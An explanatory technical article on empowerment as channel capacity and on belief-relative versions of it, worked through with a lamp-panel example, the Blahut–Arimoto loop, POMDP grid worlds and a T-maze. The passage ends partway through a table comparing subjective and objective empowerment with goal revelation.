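# Measuring people's options by their own model of the world: belief-relative empowerment

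## What is empowerment, and where does a model of the world enter it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a dot in a simulated grid. Empowerment is measured in bits. Zero bits means that nothing the agent does makes a difference, one bit means it can reliably choose between two outcomes, and two bits means it can reliably choose among four. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose measure for organisms and machines. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. Klyubin and his colleagues suggested that all three are cases of having more options.

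Researchers have since put the measure to a second use, in work on AI systems that assist people. An assistant that tries to raise a person's empowerment does not have to guess what the person wants, because the calculation does not involve a goal. It does require a world model, which is a description, right or wrong, of the possible states, the available actions and what each action leads to. Researchers usually take that description from the true workings of a simulated world, or from the assistant's own model. The result can therefore include options that the person cannot see or does not know how to use. Several other measures start instead from what the person observes and believes, and their changes are easiest to follow after an explanation of the ordinary version.

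### Channel capacity and the lamp panel

Counting the available actions would be the simplest way to measure options. It fails because two actions can have the same result, and because one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues turned to information theory, which Claude Shannon created in 1948 to describe messages travelling over noisy lines. Treat the action, A, as the message that goes in, and the outcome, S′, as the message that comes out. The mutual information between them is the number of bits that the outcome reveals, on average, about the action:

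I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons on a panel, and one of two lamps lights. A switch hidden behind the panel sets the wiring to either straight, where each button lights the lamp on the same side, or crossed, where each button lights the lamp on the opposite side.

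Fix the wiring as straight, and suppose that the person presses the two buttons equally often. Beforehand the outcome is a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), and to anyone who knows the button it is a certainty (0 bits), so the mutual information is 1 bit. Someone who presses left nine times in ten produces only about 0.47 bits, since an observer could mostly have guessed the lamp anyway. That is awkward for a measure of options, because the second person has the same panel and the same two choices. Channel capacity gets rid of the dependence on habit by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can give. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes:

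empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. For the panel the best p(a) is half and half, and the answer is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit when the wiring is crossed. The capacity depends on whether the outcomes differ, and which button goes with which lamp is irrelevant to it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a close relative of this point. If someone rewires an interface so that every goal a person pursues yields the wrong outcome, the mutual information between goals and outcomes stays exactly where it was, while the person's chance of success drops to zero.

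Noise lowers the capacity. If a loose contact lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the panel's capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. For noisy channels in general, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best p(a) iteratively. Without noise, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. An "action" can also be a sequence of moves. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also 2005) gives the example of an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still. It can reach 5 cells in one move and 13 in two, which gives 2.32 and 3.70 bits.

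The maximising p(a) is used to score a situation and does not predict what the agent will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent beside a cliff. Being able to jump counts towards its empowerment, but an agent that wants to stay empowered will not jump. They add that this only works if the agent correctly models what happens if it steps off.

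### From sensor readings to world states

In the 2005 definition, the outcome S′ was the agent's own later sensor reading. Whether two actions have different results depends on what you observe, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted to judge this from the agent's perspective. In one of their examples, turning a page with the left or right hand leaves the same page showing, but the two movements feel different. In another, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the effect, even indirectly, you will never know you have this control, so the definition doesn't count it. The companion paper describes empowerment as an agent's "perceived amount of influence or control".

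An experiment in that companion paper measures the difference. An agent walks on a grid that holds one box, which it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its five-move empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. If it also senses the box's position, the value rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. The agent can do the same things in both cases, but in the second it can distinguish results that differ only in where the box ends up.

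"Perceived" here means only that the result registers on the agent's sensor, whether or not the agent understands how to bring it about. The original 2005 measure therefore depends on the agent's senses but not on its beliefs. A person who can see the lamps but has no idea what the buttons do still has a full bit of empowerment at the lamp panel, because the lamps respond to the buttons. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that an outside observer can calculate the value for an agent that knows nothing about empowerment.

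Much of the later work also dropped the sensors and let S′ stand for the state of the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describe empowerment as a capacity between actions and states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also uses future states, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the 2005 definition in that form. Some recent papers still use the older version. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines the measure over observations, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps a sensor that selects which parts of the state count, with the full state as a special case.

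The substitution is harmless for an agent that sees everything relevant, but otherwise it can matter a good deal. If the two lamps are behind frosted glass, the person sees a glow but can't tell which lamp it comes from. The panel's capacity is then still 1 bit over states, but zero over observations. According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, capacity over states can exceed capacity over observations by at most the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain after the agent has looked. That uncertainty is 1 bit in this example, so the gap is as large as the bound allows.

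### Where a model enters

To evaluate the capacity formula for the panel, somebody has to supply four things, and each can come from a model that is incomplete or wrong.

- The current state. For the panel this is the position of the switch. In a maze it is where the agent stands, and empowerment varies from cell to cell.
- The effect of each action, that is, the probability of each outcome given each action. Someone who thinks the power is off would write down 0 bits for a panel that works perfectly well.
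- The list of actions. Suppose that pressing both buttons at once lights both lamps. Anyone who thinks of this has three outcomes to choose from, or about 1.58 bits. The list also fixes how many moves ahead the calculation goes, and as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out, features of the world beyond that horizon have no influence on the result.
- The outcomes counted as different. Frosted glass merges two outcomes into one. It is just as easy to err in the other direction: if "left lamp, pressed with the left hand" and "left lamp, pressed with the right hand" count separately, single presses yield four outcomes and 2 bits, with no more control over the lamps than before. Salge and colleagues take this to its limit with an agent whose sensor records every action it has ever taken. All its action sequences then lead to different readings, and every place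 in the world gets the same score.

A researcher who has programmed a simulated world can read all four off the code, but an agent working out its own empowerment cannot. Salge and colleagues note in passing in their 2013 survey that a poor world model can skew the value, so the agent computes only "the agent's approximation of its own empowerment, based on its world model". The actual value depends on the agent's body and the world it is in. In the rest of the survey, they mostly work with known, objective states.

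Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the two quantities objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, and subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. The more accurate the agent's beliefs, the closer subjective empowerment comes to objective empowerment. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues used the same two words differently. They called state information "objective" when the calculation starts from the real state of the world, and "subjective" when it starts only from what the agent's sensor history reveals. Their distinction concerns ignorance of the current state, the first item on the list above. Wilson and colleagues' distinction concerns the second item, where an agent can be confidently mistaken as well as ignorant.

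### When an assistant does the calculation

So far, an agent has been measuring its own options, and the only possible mismatch has been between its model and the world. Salge and Polani proposed a robot that would choose its actions to maximise the capacity from a human's actions to that human's later sensor readings, and so protect the human's ability to act. They begin by assuming that the agent already has a sufficiently accurate model of the effects of actions in its surroundings, and leave the difficulties of acquiring one until later in the paper. One of their simulations hints at how much the results can depend on such assumptions. In it, they measured the robot's own empowerment in a room with a person, where the robot shuts down if the person comes too close. When they changed only the assumption about how the person would move, the map of high and low empowerment around the person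 also changed.

When an assistant measures someone else's options, the assistant's model, the person's model and the world can disagree. Suppose the switch on the panel is crossed. The person used the panel last week, when the switch was straight, and assumes it still is. The assistant has the manufacturer's wiring diagram, which may be out of date. Empowerment is 1 bit in all three versions, so nobody could detect the disagreement from that number alone.

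Now suppose the diagram also shows that pressing both buttons together produces a third outcome, which has never occurred to the person. The assistant computes 1.58 bits, while the person's own model supports only 1. The assistant is right about what would happen, but the person will not press both buttons unless somebody suggests it. The assistant's model is not always the better one, however. If a contact in this panel broke years ago and the person has learned to work around it, the assistant's figure includes an option that does not exist.

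### Hidden states, beliefs and three measures

A hidden state is a feature of the situation that affects outcomes but the person does not directly see, like the switch. A belief is the set of probabilities the person gives to the hidden states or to the rules of the world. Someone with no idea about the wiring gives each position of the switch a probability of one half. If that person knows what both wirings do and the lamps are reliable, they can work out the switch's position from a single press.

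In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) uses a small example. An agent with a limited store of energy lives on a five-by-five grid with two feeding sites in opposite corners, and each site may be full or empty. The agent can find out whether a site is full only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its reading for that site is "full" or "empty" with equal probability. The agent therefore keeps a belief about each site, which is the probability that the site is full, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Its position, energy and beliefs together contain all the information useful for choosing its next move.

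Agents of this kind know the rules and are uncertain only about the state. People can also be wrong about the rules, which is one reason there is more than one measure of belief-relative empowerment. That term covers any measure of options that depends on what the person observes or believes. Belief-state empowerment is the capacity for someone who knows the rules but is uncertain about the hidden state, such as a person who understands both wirings but cannot tell which one is in force. Subjective empowerment is the capacity that follows from the effects the person believes actions have, whether or not those beliefs are true. Effective power, from the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham, is a count rather than a capacity. It is the number of goals a person would attain by acting on their own beliefs, when the best available model determines what those actions lead to.

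## How is empowerment computed for someone who sees only part of the situation?

Suppose a person knows what the lamp panel does under either wiring but cannot see the switch. The capacity formula takes a single channel from buttons to lamps, but this person has two, one for each switch position, and a belief about which one applies. Belief-state empowerment averages the two channels, weighted by the probability the person assigns to each, and computes the capacity of the resulting channel.

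### From belief to bits

Bayes' rule supplies the belief. Say the person starts at 50/50 and catches sight of the switch in poor light, where such glimpses are right nine times in ten. It looks straight. That impression has a probability of 0.9 if the switch is straight and 0.1 if it is crossed, so the new belief in "straight" is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Another independent glimpse that agrees would raise it to about 0.99. If the hidden state can change without the person's action (someone else may flip the switch overnight), the person first adjusts the old belief for the chance of a change, then updates it with the new observation.

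The next step averages the effects of each action over the belief:

P(s′ | a, b) = Σₕ b(h) P(s′ | a, h)

Here h is the hidden state and b(h) is the probability the person assigns to it. Under a 90/10 belief, the left button lights the left lamp with probability 0.9 and the right lamp with probability 0.1, and the right button does the reverse. Under a 50/50 belief, each button lights each lamp with probability 0.5, so as far as the person can tell, it makes no difference which one they press.

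The capacity is 0 bits for a 50/50 belief and 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits for a 90/10 belief, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone who can see the switch has the full 1 bit. So a person who has no idea how a panel is wired can have zero empowerment even when the panel works perfectly.

The panel with the loose contact also scored 0.53 bits. For a single press, a reliable panel that the person is unsure about gets the same score as an unreliable one that they understand perfectly. The scores differ later because the person can resolve their uncertainty about the reliable panel by watching a lamp, which wouldn't fix a loose contact.

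### The Blahut–Arimoto loop

On the panel, symmetry gives away the best p(a), which is half and half. In general a computer has to search for it, and Salge and colleagues set out the loop that does so:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ P(s′ | a, b) log₂ [P(s′ | a, b) / P(s′ | b)], summing over outcomes. P(s′ | b) is the average outcome distribution under the current p(a), so d(a) measures how far this action's results stand out from the average.
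3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score, Σ p(a) d(a), stops changing.

The score in step 4 is the mutual information. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* explains that this is the average distance between each action's outcomes and the overall mix of outcomes.

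Suppose the switch is visibly straight and the panel has a third button that duplicates the left one. The loop starts by giving each button a probability of one third, so the left lamp lights two times in three and the score is 0.92 bits. The right button has the more distinctive result, with a d of 1.58 against 0.58 for each of the others. After one round, the right button has a probability of a half, each of the other two has a quarter, and the score is 1 bit. Further rounds change nothing. The duplicate therefore adds no empowerment, even though the algorithm's input did not label it as a duplicate.

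Noisy channels usually take more rounds of the loop. When nobody can write down the outcome probabilities, researchers can estimate them from samples. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by playing out many sequences of moves, counting where they ended and running the loop on the counts. The paper mostly assumes full observation. Its extension to partially observable settings uses the agent's current observation, which can contain less information than a belief. For example, someone who sees a lit lamp but has forgotten which button they pressed learns nothing about the wiring.

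### Two feeding sites and a five-move horizon

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put the whole calculation into one formula:

C(s, b) = max over p(aⁿ) of E[ log ( P(oₜ₊ₙ | aⁿ, s, b) / P(oₜ₊ₙ | s, b) ) ]

In their grid world, s is the agent's position and energy, which it can see, and b is its belief about the two feeding sites. A sequence of n actions is aⁿ, and oₜ₊ₙ is what the agent observes after the last of them, namely its position, its energy and a reading for each site. The fraction compares the probability of that observation after one particular sequence with its probability averaged over all sequences. E stands for the average over sequences and observations. (To compute C for somebody else, an assistant would also have to know their b, which is a difficulty of its own.)

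Every step costs the agent one unit of energy. Arriving at a full site adds 15 units, up to a maximum of 30, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. At each step, a full site stays full with probability 0.8, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. When an agent walks away from a full site, its belief that the site is still full therefore falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61 over the next three steps, and continues towards 0.5.

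Since beliefs vary continuously, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rounded them to steps of 0.1, which gives 11 values per site and 121 pairs. The grid has 25 cells, so there are 3,025 combinations of position and belief at each energy level. Each combination needs its own run of Blahut–Arimoto, typically about 50 rounds. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote checked that steps of 0.1 were fine enough by comparing them with steps of 0.01, but they did this for a different objective in the same paper, not for empowerment.

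The length of the horizon adds more to the computation. With five possible actions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten. The open-loop calculation cannot reuse results from neighbouring states, so it has to go through every sequence again for each state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stopped at five moves and ruled out ten because it would take too much computation.

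The agent that maximised C went to one feeding site and stayed close to it, exploring a little nearby. The sites are eight moves apart, so no five-move sequence from one reaches the other. A second reason is probably that energy is part of what the agent observes, so near a full site the sequences that include a meal end differently from those that don't. An agent in the same grid that instead maximised the variety of its future paths travelled between the sites about 13 times per thousand steps. It also planned with an effective horizon of around 100 steps, so the contrast is partly due to how far ahead each agent planned.

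### Plans made in advance and plans that react

C(s, b) measures open-loop empowerment, which assumes that the agent chooses all n actions before it starts. The calculation carries the belief forward through the sequence but leaves out anything the agent might observe on the way. The grid agent did observe its surroundings and update its belief after each real move, but its score was calculated as if it would observe nothing during the next five moves. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on earlier observations.

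Consider the panel example again, with a 50/50 belief about the wiring, but now with two presses and only the last lamp counted. There are four fixed sequences of presses, and each is equally likely to end with the left or the right lamp, so the open-loop value is 0 bits. But a person who watches the first lamp learns the wiring and can then choose which lamp lights last, which gives them one bit of control with the same panel and starting belief.

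*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) captures this by changing the channel's input from a list of actions to an "option", a rule for acting that can respond to events. One option is "find out the wiring, then light the left lamp", and another is the same rule for the right lamp. Empowerment is 1 bit because the two options lead to different lamps.

Gregor and colleagues built a grid to show how badly open-loop empowerment can mislead. In it, a narrow corridor leads to an open square coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment, computed exactly for one to six moves, is low inside the square and drops further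 as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks as it moves can cross the square safely, and in the experiment it learned options that ended all over the square.

They also compared trained agents in grids where the environment randomly pushes the agent around. In a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms and 25-step options, the agent without feedback could reach the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable states (about 2.2 bits), and the agent with feedback could reach 45.9 (about 5.5 bits). On a small open grid with six-step options, the figures were 2.7 and 5.8 states. These figures partly reflect how well each agent had learned, but the gap is large. It goes against a 2013 guess by Salge and colleagues that feedback would matter little in most scenarios. Their guess is right for a deterministic world whose state the agent knows, because the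 agent learns nothing new by observing it. It is wrong when the world is noisy or when the agent has the kind of ignorance described in the panel example.

### Directed information

Feedback makes influence harder to measure. Suppose someone has cut the panel's wires and the lamps now light at random. The person hasn't noticed, and always presses the button under the lamp that lit last. The record of presses and lamps shows a strong connection, and ordinary mutual information counts it, although no press has affected any lamp. Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, leaves out the influence of lamps on presses:

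I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the current observation, beyond what earlier observations already provided. If the wires are cut, every term is zero.

Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), brought this quantity into work on empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) that Capdepuy's definition, unlike the original, lets the agent react and counts the whole sequence of observations rather than only the last. They call the flow in the opposite direction, from what an agent observes to what it does, the agent's plasticity. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and that an agent can face a trade-off between plasticity and its own empowerment.

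On the panel, directed information counts the whole sequence of lamps, so its maximum for two presses at 50/50 is 1 bit even for a person who never looks up between presses. Pressing the same button twice lights the same lamp twice, and pressing different buttons lights different lamps, so this person controls whether the two lamps match. Only a person who watches can choose which lamp lights last, yet both get the same score. Anyone who cares about the final outcome would do better to count only that outcome and use reactive rules as the input, as Gregor and colleagues do.

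Ruiz-Serra and colleagues choose the directed form for a human who sees the state while acting, and say that none of the usual versions gives a higher value. Its value is at least as high as the open-loop one because it also allows fixed sequences of actions. It is also at least as high as the value based only on the final state, because that state is part of the sequence of states that the directed form counts.

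*Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs* (Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou, 2026) defines a capacity for partially observable settings as the largest long-run directed information per step from actions to observations, within a limit on average cost. The paper proves that the best strategy depends on the belief and on a probability distribution over beliefs. The distribution appears because the formula compares two predictions of the next observation, one based on past actions and observations and the other on past observations alone. Past observations alone don't determine which belief the agent has reached.

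That result allows a step-by-step recursion that avoids listing every sequence but has to work with distributions over distributions. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) has a similar recursion for the directed information from actions to states.

Some systems don't require the enumeration. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) studies linear systems with Gaussian noise, in which a continuous control signal is followed by a single reading from a noisy sensor. The paper limits the signal's power, because unlimited power would carry unlimited information. Its method splits the signal into components and gives the most power to those that stand out most from the noise, and none to those that are too faint. In the simulations, only a limited stretch of the control signal contributed, because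 the effects of earlier inputs gradually fade. Researchers can therefore use the dynamics to guide their choice of horizon, which they otherwise have to pick by hand. However, the paper assumes that the starting state is known and only the final reading is noisy, so an unseen switch at the start would be a further complication.

### The T-maze

Wilson and colleagues give a small example in which an agent gains empowerment by learning something. A T-shaped maze has cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, and the two possible arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or go down to a cue, an arrow showing which side the cheese is on. Once the agent enters either arm, it can't leave, and it sees the same thing forever, whatever it does.

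They score one move at a time, counting four observations: cheese, shock, arrow left and arrow right.

| Situation | What the agent expects | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right each give cheese or shock at even odds; the cue gives an arrow | 1 bit |
| Inside an arm | Every action gives the same observation as before | 0 bits |
| After the cue | One arm gives cheese, the other a shock, and the cue the same arrow again | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

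At the start the agent has three actions, but going left and going right have identical prospects and count as one. The arrow separates them. (Wilson and colleagues gave the agent correct beliefs about the maze, so subjective and objective empowerment agree here.)

The trap also shows that an agent's ability to observe depends on its control, as well as the reverse. An agent that can't affect what it observes can't go and look at anything. Csaky proves a result of this type for cases where sensing is clear only under certain conditions, such as standing in the right place. If those conditions don't arise without the agent's help, an agent that ends up with no uncertainty must have had some control over them.

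Wilson and colleagues warn that their result does not appear in the ready-made T-maze in pymdp, a software library for this kind of model. Each observation in that maze combines one of four positions, one of three rewards and one of two arrow directions, giving 24 possible observations. Each action leads to a different position and therefore to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and the cue adds nothing. They had to build a simpler maze to get the result in the table.

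The panel has the same problem when the pressing hand counts as part of the outcome, because a single press at 50/50 then scores 1 bit instead of zero. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. That would solve the problem in their maze, but the calculation would then require some information about what the agent wants, and part of empowerment's appeal was that it didn't.

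### Can information lower the score?

By the person's own lights, information never lowers expected empowerment. Let Y be a piece of information that arrives before the person acts, such as a glimpse of the switch. It takes the value y with probability P(y), by the person's own reckoning, and leads to the belief b_y. Under Bayes' rule these later beliefs average out to the present belief b, so the present channel is the same average of the later channels. Now take the p(a) that is best for b, and keep it whatever Y turns out to be:

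C(b) = I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′, Y) = I(A; S′ | Y) ≤ Σ P(y) C(b_y)

The inequality on the left holds because the outcome and Y together give at least as much information about the action as the outcome alone. The equality holds because the person chooses the action in the same way whatever the value of Y, so Y alone gives no information about the action. On the right, the person may pick a different p(a) for each value of Y, which cannot lower the value. More generally, capacity is a convex function of the channel, so the capacity of an average channel is at most the average of the capacities.

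The two inequalities correspond to two benefits that Capdepuy distinguishes. Someone who knows more about the state can better tell the effects of their actions apart, and can also adapt their choice of actions to the state. In the T-maze, one optimal p(a) at the start gives the cue a probability of one half and each arm one quarter, which yields 1 bit. If the agent is told where the cheese is and keeps those probabilities, it gets 1.5 bits. Changing the probabilities to one third each adds the remaining 0.085 bits. On the panel, all of the gain comes from telling effects apart, because an even split between the two actions is best in every case.

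Salge and colleagues, who credit the proof to Capdepuy, write that empowerment without any information about the state is at most the average empowerment with partial information, which is at most the average with full information. For the panel, the three values are 0, 0.53 and 1 bit. They add that there is a minimum amount of information needed to reach the full value. For example, someone who knows the position of the switch gains no empowerment from also learning the panel's serial number.

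The guarantee applies to the average, so a particular piece of news can still lower the score. Suppose the wiring is known to be straight, but the power has an even chance of being off, in which case neither lamp lights. The mixture of these two cases has a capacity of half a bit. Checking the power changes the score to 1 bit if the power is on or zero if it is off, which averages to the original half bit.

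The derivation also assumes that gathering the information uses no resources and doesn't change the situation. A grid agent that walks eight cells to inspect the other feeding site uses energy, so the inequality doesn't show that the trip is worthwhile.

The most important assumption is that the probabilities P(y) are the person's own. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the wiring is crossed when it is in fact straight, and gets a glimpse that is right nine times in ten. The person expects to see "crossed" with probability 0.82, which would raise their empowerment from 0.53 to about 0.90 bits. Seeing "straight" would bring their belief to 50/50 and their empowerment to zero. They therefore expect the glimpse to raise their empowerment to 0.74 bits on average. An observer who knows that the wiring is straight gives the person a 0.9 probability of seeing "straight", and so expects their empowerment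 to fall to about 0.09 bits. Seeing "straight" would lower the person's empowerment even though it moves their belief closer to the truth, because empowerment here depends on how sure the belief is, not on whether it is correct.

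## What does the measure show when the person's model is wrong?

Someone who is completely sure of the wrong wiring has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit, the same as a person who can see the switch. Subjective empowerment is the control a person believes they have, while objective empowerment is the control they could have in principle. Wilson and colleagues write that one would ideally measure "true empowerment" instead of either, meaning what the agent can actually do.

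They see two obstacles to defining it. One is false belief. The other is that capacity allows for every possible way of choosing actions, while an agent with goals will use only a few. Their example is a footballer with the ball, who has high "potential" empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the player really has only one choice, so the "actual" empowerment is smaller. Taken literally, this second correction goes too far, because it would leave anyone who knew exactly what they wanted with no options. By their own account, an agent in their T-maze that wants the cheese always has an actual empowerment of zero, because it always visits the cue and then takes the arm with the cheese.

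Wilson and colleagues had no operational definition of true empowerment, so they computed the subjective, potential kind and made the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions correct. They therefore showed that the cue raises empowerment for an ignorant agent, but did not test a mistaken one. Suppose the agent in their maze wrongly thinks that the arrow points to the shock. After the cue it still expects three different results from its three actions, and it is right that they differ, so it scores 1.585 bits both subjectively and objectively. It gets this score even though its mistake then leads it into the arm with the shock, where it can't get out.

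### State errors, effect errors and option errors

A channel can be written as a table with a row for each action, a column for each outcome, and a probability in each cell. If there is a hidden state, there is a separate table for each of its values. A person can be wrong about the actions, the outcomes, the probabilities, or the hidden state.

In a state error, the person uses the wrong table from the stack. For example, someone who knows what cars do might plan to drive to the station, believing that the car is outside, when their partner has taken it.

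In an effect error, the table itself has the wrong numbers. For example, someone comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees so that the rooms will warm faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on and off, so the higher setting changes when the heating stops but doesn't warm the rooms any faster.

In an option error, the table has the wrong rows or columns. It may be missing an option, as when a phone owner goes to a copy shop because she has never heard that her phone can scan documents. It may also include an invented option, such as a late bus that a traveller counts on but the company withdrew last month.

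The same mistake about the panel can be a state error or an effect error. One person knows about the switch and thinks it is set to straight. Another has never heard of a switch and thinks the left button lights the left lamp. Both compute 1 bit, and if the wiring is crossed, both are wrong about what the left button does. Suppose each presses the left button and the right lamp lights. If the first person had even a 1% doubt about the switch setting, they can use Bayes' rule to update and become certain that the wiring is crossed. The second person gave this event a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, and they need a new model.

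Option errors that leave out rows or columns also limit how high the capacity can be. A table's capacity is at most the base-2 logarithm of its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Someone who lists two buttons and two lamps can't get above 1 bit, however they fill in the cells. If pressing both buttons lights both lamps, the true table has three rows and three columns and a capacity of 1.58 bits. Updating on evidence about the two listed rows will never add the third, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among possibilities the person has already listed.

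A missing option is different from an effect error, even though the measure can give the same number for both. Adding a row for "press both" and saying that the person believes it does nothing special leaves the number unchanged, because a row that duplicates another adds no capacity. But a person who thinks an action is useless will correct that belief the first time they happen to try it, while a person who has never thought of the action has no reason to try it.

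Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) modeled this situation formally in *MDPs with Unawareness*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the decision maker has a complete list of actions and may have to learn what they do. In their version, she starts with only some of the actions available in each state, plus a special "explore" action that may reveal another. One of their examples is a first-time video-game player who thinks only the arrow keys matter and is unaware that the game also responds to eye movements.

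A discovery function gives the probability that exploring will reveal a new action, given how many actions remain to be found and how often exploring has already failed. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each failure, because there is less surface left to search, but a mathematician looking for a proof becomes less hopeful, because there may not be one. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chance of discovery is too low, no method of learning will reliably bring the player to near-optimal play. This can be true even when the player knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

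Missing states cause much less trouble in this model, because the player can reach and see an unfamiliar state by taking a known action. Experience therefore tends to fill in a missing column of the table but not a missing row. Exploring leaves the state of the game unchanged in this model, so a one-step empowerment calculation over game states would score it no higher than standing still, even though it is the only action that can add to the player's list of known actions.

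Believing in options that don't exist inflates a person's score. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) deliberately creates this kind of error in a small simulated world where something changes on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does. Empowerment is 1 bit if the modeller treats the schedule as the agent's action, and 0 if the modeller treats it as part of the environment. The paper also excludes any sequence of actions that would exceed the agent's starting budget. A person who has forgotten that their account is empty would still include those sequences.

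### A dead panel, a distrusted panel and a crossed one

Suppose somebody has cut the power to the lamp panel, but the person believes the panel works. Their subjective empowerment is 1 bit, but their objective empowerment is 0 because every press leaves the panel dark.

Records of past presses can mislead an assistant about this. In the earlier example of the cut wires, presses and lamps were strongly correlated because the lamps influenced the presses, although no press had any effect. Salge and colleagues guard against this problem by defining the channel through interventions, meaning what happens when someone sets the action regardless of everything else. Observed records give the right table only when the action and the outcome have no common cause and the outcome doesn't influence the action.

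In the reverse case, the panel works but the person thinks it is dead. Subjective empowerment is 0 and objective empowerment is 1 bit. The objective figure is correct about the panel, but this person will not benefit from the panel because they see no point in pressing a button. They may therefore never discover their mistake, whereas someone who thinks a dead panel works will find out at the next press.

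These two cases suggest a simple candidate for true empowerment, which is the smaller of the two numbers. It gives 0 for both panels, and that seems right. It fails when the wiring is crossed and the person is sure that it is straight:

| Button | Lamp the person expects | Lamp that lights |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Right | Left |

Subjective and objective empowerment are both 1 bit, so the smaller of the two is also 1 bit, even though every press lights the wrong lamp.

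Swapping the names of two outcomes changes neither H(S′) nor H(S′ | A), the two terms of the mutual information, so capacity stays the same. Comparing the expected lamp with the actual one would reveal the mistake, but capacity is computed from one table at a time, and each table is fine on its own.

A more careful combination doesn't help either. One could find the p(a) that is best according to the person's beliefs, then apply it to the true effects. On the crossed panel the person's best p(a) is half and half, and half and half on the true wiring gives 1 bit again. (On the distrusted panel this recipe has no definite answer. If every action seems to do nothing, every p(a) is equally good, and the result can be anything from 0 to 1 bit.)

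*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes two ways to raise an agent's empowerment. One is to fit the mind to the world, as science does, and the other is to fit the world to the mind, as engineering does. On the crossed panel, someone could tell the person about the wiring or flip the switch. Either would give the person the lamp they want every time, but neither would change the subjective or the objective score. On the dead panel, telling the person the truth would lower subjective empowerment from 1 bit to 0. More knowledge can therefore leave the subjective score unchanged or lower it, which becomes a practical problem once an assistant is trying to raise that score.

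### Revealing a goal without reaching it

An obvious response is to bring the person's goal into the calculation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this with a quantity they call goal revelation. Let G be the goal the person is pursuing, which an observer doesn't know, and let ξ be the whole course of events that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information between them:

I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

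This is the average number of bits an observer would learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. Unlike empowerment, it depends on what the person actually does. If the person behaves the same way whatever they want, it is zero.

For the lamp panel, the two goals are "light the left lamp" and "light the right lamp", and they are equally likely. We assume that a person who believes the panel is dead doesn't press anything. Values are in bits, except in the last column.

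| Panel and belief | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment | Goal revelation | Wanted lamp lights |
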